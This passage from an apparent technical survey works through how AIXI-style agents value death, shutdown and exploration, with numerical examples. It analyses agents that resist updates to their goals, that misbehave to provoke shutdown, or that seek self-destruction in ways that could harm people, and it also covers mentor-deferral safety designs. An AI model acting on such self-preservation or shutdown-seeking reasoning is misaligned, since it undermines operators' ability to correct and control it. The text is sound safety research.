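For any sequence of death probabilities, there is a semimeasure with exactly those losses. If the danger in the lock example destroys the agent instead of replacing its code, the environment is a semimeasure with a loss of 0.1 per step when the agent is unlocked and 0.01 when it is locked.

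A more familiar way to model death is an absorbing state, a trap in which the agent receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. Here the designer has to choose a reward for being dead. Martin and colleagues connect the two models by turning any environment μ into a second environment μ′:

1. Add a new "death percept" with a reward of 0.
2. Keep the probabilities of all the ordinary percepts as they were.
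3. Give the death percept whatever probability was missing.
4. Once the death percept has appeared, return it at every later step.

The probabilities in μ′ sum to 1. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value in μ′ as in μ (Theorem 5). They write the value as a sum over future steps and over the percept sequences that could lead up to each step. Each sequence contributes the reward at its last step, multiplied by the weight of that step and the probability of the sequence. A sequence without the death percept has the same probability in both environments and so contributes the same amount. A sequence that contains the death percept also ends with it, so its last reward is 0 and it contributes nothing. With the red and green lights, the expected next reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62 in both environments.

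The agent therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, though this number appears nowhere in its prior or its utility function. In the lock example, s is the average reward after the agent loses its code. It could be any value the environment produced while a replacement was running, but it is 0 if percepts end instead.

The theorem depends on counting the rewards an agent earns before it dies. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI's original value function for an infinite horizon omits these rewards, because it includes only the rewards in futures that continue indefinitely. They describe an environment in which one action earns a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while the other earns a tiny reward and then 0 forever. An agent with the original value function takes the tiny reward because the function does not count the larger one. Meulemans and colleagues also discuss a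 definition of value under which futures that correspond to missing probability contribute nothing.

The choice of definition affects how much reward an agent gives up to survive. In an example where locking halves the agent's reward from 1 to 0.5 a step, if every reward counts, staying unlocked is worth 5.86 and locking 4.73, so the agent stays unlocked, as in the earlier example without a delusion box. If rewards count only when the agent lasts all ten steps, staying unlocked is worth 3.49 and locking 4.52, so it locks itself. Martin and colleagues use the definition in which every reward counts, which Leike and Hutter also recommend because it maximises expected reward and is easier to approximate.

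### When the agent avoids death and when it seeks it

Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows its environment. An action that leads to certain death has a value of 0 because no reward follows it. They assume that at least one available action has a value other than 0, since otherwise the agent has no interesting decision to make.

Suppose first that no reward is ever negative. Then the value of the other action cannot be negative, and by assumption it is not 0, so it is positive. The agent therefore never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death (Theorem 7).

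If every reward is negative, any action that leaves some chance of another percept has a negative value. A lethal action has a value of 0, so it is the best one available, and the agent takes it as soon as it can (Theorem 8). Martin and colleagues describe the reversed range of rewards as −1 to 0, but the proof needs rewards strictly below 0, because an agent that could earn exactly 0 at every step would be indifferent between that and dying.

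In the lock example, an agent that earns 0.5 a step values locking at 4.73 and staying unlocked at 2.93, so it locks its code. If it earns −0.5 a step instead, the values become −4.73 and −2.93, and it leaves its code unlocked because it expects to die sooner that way.

This is surprising because the second agent's rewards are the first agent's rewards minus 1, and subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change behaviour. If the interaction always lasts ten steps, subtracting 1 from each reward lowers the value of every policy by 10, so the best policy remains the best. When the agent can die, the 1 is subtracted only on the steps for which it is alive. This lowers the value of locking itself by 9.47 and the value of not locking itself by 5.86, which is enough to reverse its preference. Leike and Hutter therefore restrict the usual rule about rescaling rewards to environments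 whose probabilities sum to 1.

The rule holds again if the subtraction also applies after death. With a reward of −0.5 while alive and −1 while dead, locking is worth −5.27 and staying unlocked −7.07. Both totals are exactly 10 lower than the original ones, so the agent still locks itself. For this, the designer has to add an explicit death percept to the model and set its reward, because the implicit reward for missing probability stays at 0 when the other rewards change. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the agent's choice in either case, because it scales the advantage of locking without changing its sign.

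Neither theorem covers an agent with some positive and some negative rewards, but the same reasoning applies. The agent chooses certain death if its best alternative has a total value below 0. Suppose it would receive a reward of −0.5 on each of three steps, then 0.5 on each of the next seven. If all the steps count equally, the total is 2 and the agent chooses to live. If the first step has a weight of 1/2 and each later step has half the weight of the one before, the total is about −0.38, and the agent takes a lethal action if it has one. An agent with a short horizon may therefore destroy itself to avoid early negative rewards that a more patient agent would accept.

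The theorems also concern only death that is certain. An agent with positive rewards will still accept a risk of death if the reward for doing so is high enough. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the environment has a probability of 1/2 of ending before the reward arrives. If the rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent takes action 1. If action 2 gave a reward of more than 3, the agent would take it every time, even though it would then receive only one reward on average before dying.

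### The same effect in practical systems

Programmers of ordinary reinforcement-learning systems have run into this problem when a training episode can end early. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied imitation learning, in which a program infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations and then trains an agent to maximise it. They found that several popular algorithms implicitly gave a reward of 0 to everything after the end of an episode. The agent therefore had a reason to prolong the episode if the learned rewards could only be positive, and to finish quickly if they could only be negative, whatever the expert had done.

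Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An imitator can instead go back to the first state once before finishing. With the positive rewards that Kostrikov and colleagues calculate for a fully trained system and a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.77 and the detour 1.06. The agent prefers the detour even if stepping backwards earns it nothing, because it collects the reward for the first move twice. The researchers fixed the problem by having the system also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, which is the practical counterpart of giving the death percept an explicit reward.

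*DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for such algorithms, includes a pair of tasks based on this problem. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every reward is 1 in the first task and −1 in the second. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes does well on the second task and badly on the first, so a researcher who ran only the second might think the algorithm had learned something. The end of an episode in these systems is a feature of the training program and destroys nothing, but it affects the agent's choices in the same way as death does in the theory.

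### A death-seeking agent as a safeguard

Martin and colleagues describe the range of rewards as a parameter that sets how strongly a universal agent tries to preserve itself. They tentatively suggest that designers could use it to build a tripwire, a mechanism that disables an agent before it becomes too powerful. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Unlike other tripwires, this one would not need an explicit condition that the agent must not violate. A sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way around any such condition.

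They concede that such an agent would be a safety risk in itself, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. They don't develop the proposal further.

The agent is useful only if it cannot die at first. Suppose it gets a reward of −0.2 per step for good work and −0.6 for bad work. While it cannot die, it does good work, just as it would if the rewards were 0.8 and 0.4. Once it discovers a lethal action, it takes that action and stops working. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent of this kind as fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts itself down instead of performing tasks.

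The tripwire also goes off when the agent becomes able to die, which is not necessarily when it becomes dangerous. An agent that has learned to unplug itself may be otherwise harmless. An agent that its operators have carefully protected from accidents might have to overpower them before it could die, and nothing in Theorem 8 implies that it would avoid doing so.

Threats of shutdown would have the opposite of their usual effect. Suppose the agent above has a discount factor of 0.9, so that good work forever is worth −0.2/(1 − 0.9) = −2. If it works badly, its operators switch it off with probability q before each reward. Working badly is then worth

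−0.6 × (1 − q) / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − q)),

which is better than −2 once q exceeds 1/6. Vigilant operators would therefore give the agent a reason to misbehave.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defend a more developed version of the idea. They propose building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, and putting barriers in the way, such as keeping the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack its codes. The system would work for its operators in exchange for access to the safe. If it learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut down instead of using that skill to harm people. They mention the negative rewards of Martin and colleagues as a way to make the goal more robust, because a system rewarded for pressing a button might come to value the button and disconnect it from the power supply.

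Goldstein and Robinson reply to the problem of misbehaviour that designers can adjust the barriers. Operators might respond to bad behaviour with a "slow shutdown", which leaves the system running but reduces its computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone. Misbehaving would then be a poor way for the system to reach its goal. If the designers get this wrong, Goldstein and Robinson expect the system to shut itself down, and the designers can try again. This answer is reasonable for a system that can do little harm before it shuts down, but weaker for one whose quickest route to shutdown is itself catastrophic. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge such cases. A system with access to a bomb might kill many people while destroying itself, and one that regarded all its copies as parts of itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that none survived.

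An agent that seeks death may still resist other changes. Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking system to resist people who try to remove its goal of shutting down, because losing that goal would make it less likely to shut down. Negative rewards can give an agent the same reason to resist. Suppose an agent earns −0.5 a step and can end its percepts after two steps, for a total of −1. If its operators install a program that keeps working for all ten steps, the total by the original agent's utility function is −5. The agent would therefore welcome deletion but would accept any loss smaller than 4 to prevent the update.

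Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved a more general result that does not depend on rewards or semimeasures. Under a few apparently innocuous conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers what it expects after a shutdown will try to get the button pressed. Thornley wants agents to do neither. With death worth 0, an agent achieves this only if its best future is also worth exactly 0, and even the smallest change in its prospects would make it seek or resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, since doing so might be desirable if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. This makes more death-seeking agents acceptable, although Thorstad also argues that technical solutions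 to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance.

### Missing probability as ignorance

All of this assumes that missing probability means death. Wyeth and Hutter doubt it, although Hutter also co-wrote the 2016 paper. In the example with the lights, program C stops predicting, but it does not predict that the agent will die. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the missing 0.2 may represent ignorance about what comes next, in which case the agent should expect some percept without knowing which.

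They represent this ignorance by a credal set, the set of all probability measures that give each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Red can then have any probability from 0.5 to 0.7, and green has the remaining 0.3 to 0.5.

To choose an action, the agent needs a single number for each policy. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a kind of average that works even when probabilities do not sum to 1. For a utility f that is never negative, it is

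∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, taken over every threshold b from 0 upwards,

where ν(f ≥ b) is the weight that the semimeasure gives to a utility of at least b. In the example, both lights pay at least 0.4, so every threshold up to 0.4 has a weight of 1. Between 0.4 and 1, only red is high enough, with a weight of 0.5. The integral is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. This is also the lowest expected reward of any measure in the credal set, since the worst case is that all the missing probability belongs to green. An agent that maximises the Choquet integral therefore picks the policy with the best worst case.

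The death reading gave 0.62. The worst-case reading gives the same value if a reward of 0 is possible, because the worst case is then that the missing probability belongs to a percept with no reward. Wyeth and Hutter's Theorem 11 states the general result that, if the possible rewards are never negative and include 0, the Choquet integral of the total discounted reward equals AIXI's standard value, in which every reward counts. With rewards in the usual range of 0 to 1, an agent that is pessimistic about what it does not know therefore behaves the same as one that treats the missing probability as its chance of dying.

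The readings differ when rewards are negative. For the death-seeking agent, missing probability is worth 0, which is more than any reward it could get. For the pessimistic agent, missing probability is worth the lowest possible reward at every later step. Subtracting 1 from all rewards also subtracts 1 from the lowest one, so the pessimistic agent's preferences stay the same. The table applies both readings and Solomonoff normalisation to the lock example. Normalisation ignores the missing probability, which amounts to assuming that percepts continue as usual.

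| Treatment of missing probability | Earning 0.5, with rewards from 0 to 1 | Earning −0.5, with rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | Locks (4.73 against 2.93) | Stays unlocked (−4.73 against −2.93) |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | Locks (4.73 against 2.93) | Locks (−5.27 against −7.07) |
| Normalised away | Indifferent (5 either way) | Indifferent (−5 either way) |

Theorem 8 therefore depends on interpreting the missing probability as death. A pessimistic agent cannot gain by increasing that probability, whatever its rewards, so shifting its rewards below 0 would not turn the agent into a tripwire.

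But the pessimistic agent's behaviour depends on which rewards count as possible, even if the environment never gives them. In the perilous environment the only rewards are 1 and 2. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the Choquet integral for always taking action 2 is higher there than the standard value of 2/3. It is 4/3, because the worst that can follow missing probability is a reward of 1 at every step, which is what the safe action gives. The pessimistic agent therefore takes action 2, which a death-avoiding agent refuses. If the designer adds 0 to the list of possible rewards, the value of action 2 falls to 2/3, and the agent takes the safe action.

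Wyeth and Hutter's main technical argument for the Choquet integral is that if a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, it can also approximate the agent's expected utility from below. Under the death reading, this can fail when rewards are negative. They note that the improvement does not lead to better approximations of AIXI itself, for which earlier work needed only a weaker property.

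They also extend AIXI to utility functions other than a sum of rewards, which makes it harder to avoid deciding what missing probability means. Under the death reading, the designer has to give a utility to every history that stops early, and it need not be the total reward so far. An agent that looks after John Smith's health could count him as healthy on 60% of the steps after its percepts end, if someone else would take over his care. It would then prefer to survive only if it could keep him healthy on more than 60% of those steps itself, and the designer could make it indifferent by setting the two percentages equal. The utility function must be continuous, which roughly means that the distant future matters less and less. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent that does not discount the future and can claim a single reward of 1 − 1/t at any step t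 always does better by waiting one more step.

Martin and colleagues defend the death reading by arguing that semimeasures can represent any pattern of death probabilities and agree with the absorbing-state model. This shows that a designer can use a semimeasure to describe a deadly environment, but not that the missing probability in AIXI's own prior is larger when the agent is in danger. That missing probability comes from programs that stop producing output for any reason. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short introduction to the 2025 paper, Wyeth calls the death reading insufficiently justified.

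Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge a gap in the alternative, since ignorance of what comes next is not by itself a reason to assume the worst. They suggest that a better-justified form of normalisation might replace the Choquet integral. Under the existing normalisation, an agent would be indifferent to the lock whatever the reward, and would not give up even a little reward to use it.

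## What survivors learn about danger, and what exploration costs

An agent that knows its environment knows how likely each action is to kill it. AIXI has to estimate this from experience, but it can't learn from its own death because it sees nothing afterwards. Martin and colleagues treat the semimeasure loss of AIXI's beliefs, given the history so far, as its estimate of the risk. They prove three results about how this estimate changes while the agent stays alive.

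They call an environment safe if its percepts never stop, whatever the agent does, and risky otherwise. If the true environment is safe and computable, AIXI's estimated chance of dying falls to zero with probability 1 (Theorem 9). AIXI gives some weight to every computable environment, so its predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history it lives through. In a safe environment, the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to 1, so the sum of AIXI's probabilities for them must approach 1 too. AIXI's estimated chance of dying is the difference between its sum and 1.

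### The safe twin

Solomonoff normalisation turns a risky environment into a safe twin, which gives the agent the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills it. Martin and colleagues assume that the agent's prior includes this twin. The assumption is mild for AIXI, because the twin of a computable environment is also computable.

As the agent lives on, its belief in the risky environment can only stay level or fall relative to its belief in the twin (Theorem 10). After each percept, AIXI multiplies the weight of an environment by the probability which that environment gave to the percept. An environment with a 0.1 chance of death gives each percept only 0.9 times the probability that its twin does. Each survived step therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9, and after n steps

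odds of danger = prior odds × 0.9ⁿ.

Suppose an agent considers only these two environments, gives them equal prior weight, and actually faces a 0.1 chance of death per step. After it survives 20 steps, the odds of danger are 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12 to 1, so the agent gives the danger a probability of about 11%. The last column of the table applies this to the lock example, with a reward of 1 per step and none after death. It shows the most reward the agent would give up to lock itself for the next ten steps.

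| Steps survived | Belief in the danger | Estimated chance of dying next | Value of the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 1.80 |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 0.93 |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.02 |

Throughout, the true chance of dying is 10% per step and the lock's true value is 3.60, yet the agent values the lock less and less. If it had locked itself at the start, its risk would have been 1% per step. After 20 steps, its odds that the danger was real would have fallen only to 0.82, a probability of 45%. Locking early therefore preserves most of an agent's belief in the danger, which a careless agent loses if it survives.

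The factor 0.9ⁿ is also the chance of surviving n steps in the risky environment. In general, survival can reduce the odds of danger by a factor of 1,000 only if the agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving that long in the risky environment. If the twin takes ten more bits to describe than the risky environment, AIXI begins with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of danger. At a risk of 0.1 per step, it must survive 66 steps to reach even odds, and only about one agent in a thousand survives that long in the risky environment.

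### Why survival misleads

Only the agent's own death could raise its belief in the risky environment relative to the twin. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories leave anyone to observe them.

The agent's reasoning is correct. If 1,000 such agents start in the risky environment and 1,000 in the safe one, about 122 of the first group and all of the second are alive after 20 steps. About 11% of the survivors are then in the risky environment, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being there. But all 122 survivors in the risky environment underestimate their risk, and the 878 agents whose experience would have corrected the estimate are dead.

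Warnings don't help the agent distinguish the two environments either. Suppose it sees other machines burn. It would see the same thing in the twin, which copies every percept of the risky environment and differs only in sparing the agent, so the sight raises the weight of both environments equally. Only the prior can give the dangerous one more weight, perhaps because a rule that burns every machine is simpler than a rule with one exception.

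### A limit that almost no agent reaches

Theorem 11 extends the result to infinite time. If the true environment is computable and risky, AIXI's estimated chance of dying still goes to zero "with probability 1". Martin and colleagues mean probability in the true environment, so the theorem is less informative than it sounds if the agent has no chance of living forever.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that a semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure over both finite and infinite histories. The probability of a finite history in this measure is the chance that percepts end there. If the risk of ending is 0.1 at each step, histories that end before the first percept have a total probability of 0.1, those that end after one percept have 0.09, those that end after two have 0.081, and so on. These add up to 1, so infinite histories have a total probability of zero. A claim about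 the limit concerns only infinite histories, so the exceptions to the claim and the exceptions to its opposite both have probability zero.

The proof has the same weakness. Martin and colleagues add up the expected squared differences between AIXI's predictions and the twin's, show that the total is finite, and conclude that the differences go to zero. But the expectation weights each step by the agent's chance of being alive for it. If the agent had a 0.9 chance of surviving each step and the predictions always differed by 0.1, the total would still be finite, at 0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.1, even though the difference never shrinks.

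The theorem does apply to real survivors if the danger fades quickly enough. If the risk starts at 0.1 and halves at every step, the agent has about an 81% chance of living forever. But the true risk also goes to zero, so the agent's final estimate is correct. More generally, whenever an agent has a positive chance of living forever, the true risk goes to zero in almost every history in which it does.

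For a constant risk of death, the theorem is meaningful when probability is measured in the safe twin, and the proof already contains the bound this version needs. Histories in the twin never end, and along them AIXI's estimate of the risk goes to zero with probability 1, so an agent that somehow kept surviving would come to expect survival.

Even then, it might take longer than the agent is likely to live. Suppose there is only one possible percept and the twin starts with a weight of 2⁻²⁰. Each time AIXI gives itself at least a 10% chance of dying and survives, the twin's weight rises by a factor of at least 1/0.9. The weight can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most 131 times. But an agent that actually faces a 10% risk at each step has about one chance in a million of surviving 131 steps. Theorem 10 matters more for an agent with a finite life, because it holds at every step of every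 history and involves no limit.

### The cliff

Martin and colleagues also describe a danger that the agent goes on believing in. The agent stands at the edge of a cliff. One action is safe and always returns the same percept, and the other is a jump that ends its percepts for certain. AIXI never jumps, so it never survives a risk. Along the history it lives through, the risky environment and the twin give every percept the same probability, and the odds between them stay where they started. An agent that was 50% sure the jump was fatal is still 50% sure after a million safe steps. (Strictly, someone has to specify what the twin does after a jump, because normalising there would mean dividing by zero.)

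AIXI therefore learns that it will survive the actions it takes, but not necessarily that it would survive any others. Ring and Orseau's survival agent stops exploring for the same reason.

In the perilous environment from Wyeth and Hutter's paper, an agent's choice can depend heavily on its starting belief. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. Always taking the risky action is worth 2/3 if the danger is real, with a 1/2 chance of ending everything each time, but 2 if the safe twin is the true environment. An agent that considers both possibilities takes the risky action if it gives the danger a probability below 3/4.

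An agent that starts with a belief of 70% gambles at once. Each time it survives, its belief falls, first to 54%, then to 37% and 23%, so it never has a reason to stop. An agent that starts at 80% never gambles, so its belief stays at 80%.

### When to stop exploring

The agent that refuses to gamble gives up half of its possible reward forever if the danger isn't real. A designer might therefore want a guarantee that the agent will eventually find the best policy in any world. The usual guarantee is asymptotic optimality, which the computer scientists Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined in 2011. The strong form requires that in every computable environment, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy approaches the best value attainable from its current history. The weak form requires only that the average gap over time go to zero, so the agent may still have increasingly rare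 lapses.

AIXI does not meet even the weak standard, because it may stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. Action 0 always yields a reward of 0.5. Action 1 yields 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to action 1 never yielding a reward and 1/4 to it yielding 1 from the beginning, and spreads the rest over later starting steps. Its discount factor is 0.9.

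At first, one attempt at action 1 is worth making. Trying it once, and returning to action 0 if it fails, has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. It is then 102/103 sure that action 1 will never pay. Another attempt is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 = 0.455,

where 0.45 is the value of losing one step's reward and then returning to action 0. The agent stops trying. If action 1 starts to pay at step 101, the agent will never find out.

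The words "from its current history" in the definition of asymptotic optimality matter when mistakes are permanent. An agent that has fallen into a trap satisfies the definition, because no agent could do better from inside the trap. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward, and the agent cannot know beforehand which is which. No learner can guarantee a good result, but one that ends up in Hell still counts as asymptotically optimal.

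### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues prove that, under one assumption about its world, an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. The theorem holds for any event that a set of interaction histories can describe, so readers can choose their own definition, such as all later rewards being 0 or the agent's actions no longer affecting what it observes. In their setting the agent never stops receiving percepts, so destruction must be an event within an endless history.

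They define incapacitation through access to the event. An event stays accessible if all of the following exist:

- a recognisable situation that recurs infinitely often
- a computable policy that the agent could follow from that situation
- a fixed number of steps k and a fixed probability ε above 0, such that following the policy for k steps causes the event with probability at least ε

If destruction stops being accessible in this sense, the agent is incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent in the real world could normally find some way to destroy itself, so an agent that loses every way to do so has lost a great deal of ability. They compare its situation to that of a patient in a mental hospital, where even a pen can be used for self-harm.

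The No Heaven assumption is that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, the value of receiving the maximum reward forever. The agent may still get the maximum reward infinitely often. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability 1 (Theorem 1). For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, an event that never happens may stay accessible, but only in situations that do not recur with a positive long-run frequency (Theorem 2).

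The proof depends on a lemma that such an agent tries everything infinitely often. Suppose it has carried out some one-step routine ten times in a recurring situation and will never do so again. A rival world could be identical to the true one until the eleventh attempt and then pay the maximum reward forever. This rival world is computable, and the agent has the same experiences in both worlds because it never makes the eleventh attempt. Whenever the situation recurs in the rival world, the best available value is 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin. This contradicts asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's value to approach the best available value in the rival world too. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to longer routines by induction.

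The theorem follows because, if destruction stays accessible, some routine causes it with probability at least ε, and the agent keeps trying that routine. With ε = 0.01, the agent's chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 100 attempts, 0.004% after 1,000, and zero after infinitely many.

The three asymptotically optimal agents that the paper reviews try everything even in worlds where the No Heaven assumption fails. One of them, which uses Thompson sampling, picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. The other two, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to learn enough from doing so.

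The weakest part of the argument is the name "incapacitated", because an agent with defences so perfect that not even its own actions could harm it would also satisfy the definition. Becoming unable to destroy itself could therefore be a disaster or an achievement for the agent, depending on how it happened, and the theorem does not show how it happened. But an agent that has to try everything infinitely often would take deadly risks while building those defences.

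Cohen and colleagues conclude that AIXI's decision to stop exploring looks reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal. AIXI is in the same position when it stops exploring, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

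### Leaving exploration to a mentor

The online post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* sums up the practical advice as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it", and recommends leaving exploration to a person or another trusted entity. The paper applies this idea in an agent called Mentee, which usually takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. To explore, Mentee gives control to a mentor, who may be a human or an existing program and need not be an expert.

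Mentee keeps separate beliefs about its environment and the mentor's policy. At each step it calculates how much it expects to learn from sessions in which the mentor takes control for one step, two steps, and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. One-step sessions can contribute at most 1/2 to this probability, two-step sessions at most 1/6 and three-step sessions at most 1/12, so the total never exceeds 1.

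Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that its probability of deferring to the mentor therefore goes to zero (Theorem 3), and that the value of its policy eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's (Theorem 4). Neither theorem guarantees that Mentee is safe. It never explores on its own initiative, but it could generalise badly from what it has seen and destroy itself with an action that it expects to be rewarding.

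They tested a computable approximation of Mentee in a 10 by 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every later step, and a 20% chance of containing a dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee received more reward on average than the mentor and more than all three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The test was favourable to Mentee because the mentor knew where every trap was and the world was small.

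### Keeping a fear of the unprecedented

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed to be cautious when it acts for itself as well. The agent considers a set of plausible world-models and picks the policy with the best worst case. If the set is large enough, the agent has a high probability of not causing unprecedented events, even if its designers can't say in advance which events worry them. It also defers to a mentor, but less and less often.

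*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar result by widening the range of rewards the agent considers possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. An agent that has learned to expect good rewards then has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes the next action whenever the best value the agent can expect is −1 or less.

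Values are scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving a reward of −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. The mentor therefore takes over once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,999, the mentor takes over once p reaches one in a thousand.

The agent can always imagine a world that behaves like the true one until some event E first happens, and gives a reward of −L from then on. As with the cliff, nothing that happens before E is evidence against this world. The agent gives this world more weight the simpler E is to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2 to the power K(E) + C, the agent never causes E while acting for itself unless a mentor has already caused it (Corollary 6). K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant.

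The protection weakens as E becomes familiar. The agent can cause the n-th occurrence of E only if

n × log²(n + 1) > L × 2^(−K(E) − C),

with the logarithm taken to base 2. If the right-hand side is 100, the agent cannot be responsible for any of the first nine occurrences, but it may be responsible for the tenth. Suppose that each occurrence carries a 0.1 chance of disaster. The mentors then have a 39% chance of getting away with it nine times, after which the guarantee no longer applies. The agent can thus inherit its mentors' luck, much as a survivor in Theorem 10 is misled by its own.

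Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent comes to perform nearly as well as its best mentor on all but a vanishing share of steps. The agent learns from its mentors in sessions that start at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and last (ln t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps. The share of time that mentors are in control shrinks slowly. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, it is about 93% around step 1,000, about 70% around step one million and about a quarter around step one billion.

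The agent cannot be computed exactly. It also avoids good novelties along with bad ones, so it may never achieve anything its mentors could not. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

Both this guarantee and Mentee's compare the agent with a mentor placed in the agent's current situation, so an agent that has already fallen into a trap only has to do as well as a mentor would in the same trap. Plaut and colleagues use a stricter comparison, in which the mentor starts where the agent started and follows its own path. Their agent asks for help when its situation is unlike anything it has seen before. They prove that its average loss relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero.

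In exchange, they assume that the agent observes the full state of its world and can transfer what it learns between similar states, which AIXI does not assume. The guarantee also weakens as states take more dimensions to describe. With n dimensions, the total loss over T steps is at most a constant times T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring the constant, the bound on average loss per step over a million steps is about 3% of a step's reward with one dimension and over 50% with ten.

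An agent without a mentor might protect itself by declining to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either abstain for a guaranteed reward of 0 or take an action whose reward is at most 1 but may be arbitrarily negative. This caution works only if some situations are close enough to familiar ones for the agent to start exploring there. Plaut proves that when every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot safely discover where acting would earn a positive reward.

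## Whether AIXI can foresee its own destruction

An agent can avoid a fatal action only if it gives some weight to the possibility that the action is fatal. Critics have long argued that AIXI cannot do this for actions that would destroy its own hardware. If engineers somehow built AIXI and gave it a robot arm, it might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. Critics call this the anvil problem.

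Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, objects that AIXI models the world only as a source of its own experiences. In that model, percepts come in and actions go out, but nothing in the world can affect the reasoning in between. He draws on arguments by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and writes the piece as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia suggests scanning AIXI's transistors and reporting their states to it, so that it can learn how its hardware works. Bensinger replies that AIXI would still plan as if it will choose all its later actions by sound reasoning from intact memories, because its formula assumes this.

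*Embedded Agency* describes AIXI's picture of the world as having a slot for the agent. In this picture, nothing that happens in the world alters the agent.

The criticism combines three claims that one example can test: that AIXI has no hypothesis in which it is destroyed, that it has such hypotheses but cannot learn them from experience, and that it puts the wrong value on destruction.

Suppose an anvil hangs from a rope above AIXI's computer and blocks part of its camera's view. AIXI has ten equally weighted steps left and earns a reward of 0.5 per step. Cutting the rope would clear the view and raise the reward to 0.6 per step if the anvil did no harm, but the anvil would crush the computer. If AIXI assigns probability p to receiving no reward after the cut, it expects a total reward of 6(1 − p) from cutting the rope and 5 from leaving it alone. It therefore leaves the rope alone only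 if p is above 1/6.

Three different errors can lead AIXI to cut the rope and drop the anvil, and each needs a different repair. AIXI may have no hypothesis of destruction, so that p, the probability it assigns to being destroyed if it cuts the rope, is 0. It may have such a hypothesis, but with p stuck at one in a million. Or p may be 1, but its designers have lowered every reward by 1, so that leaving the rope is worth −5 and cutting it is worth 0. In that case AIXI cuts the rope even though it is certain that this will destroy it.

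### Hypotheses in which the anvil is fatal

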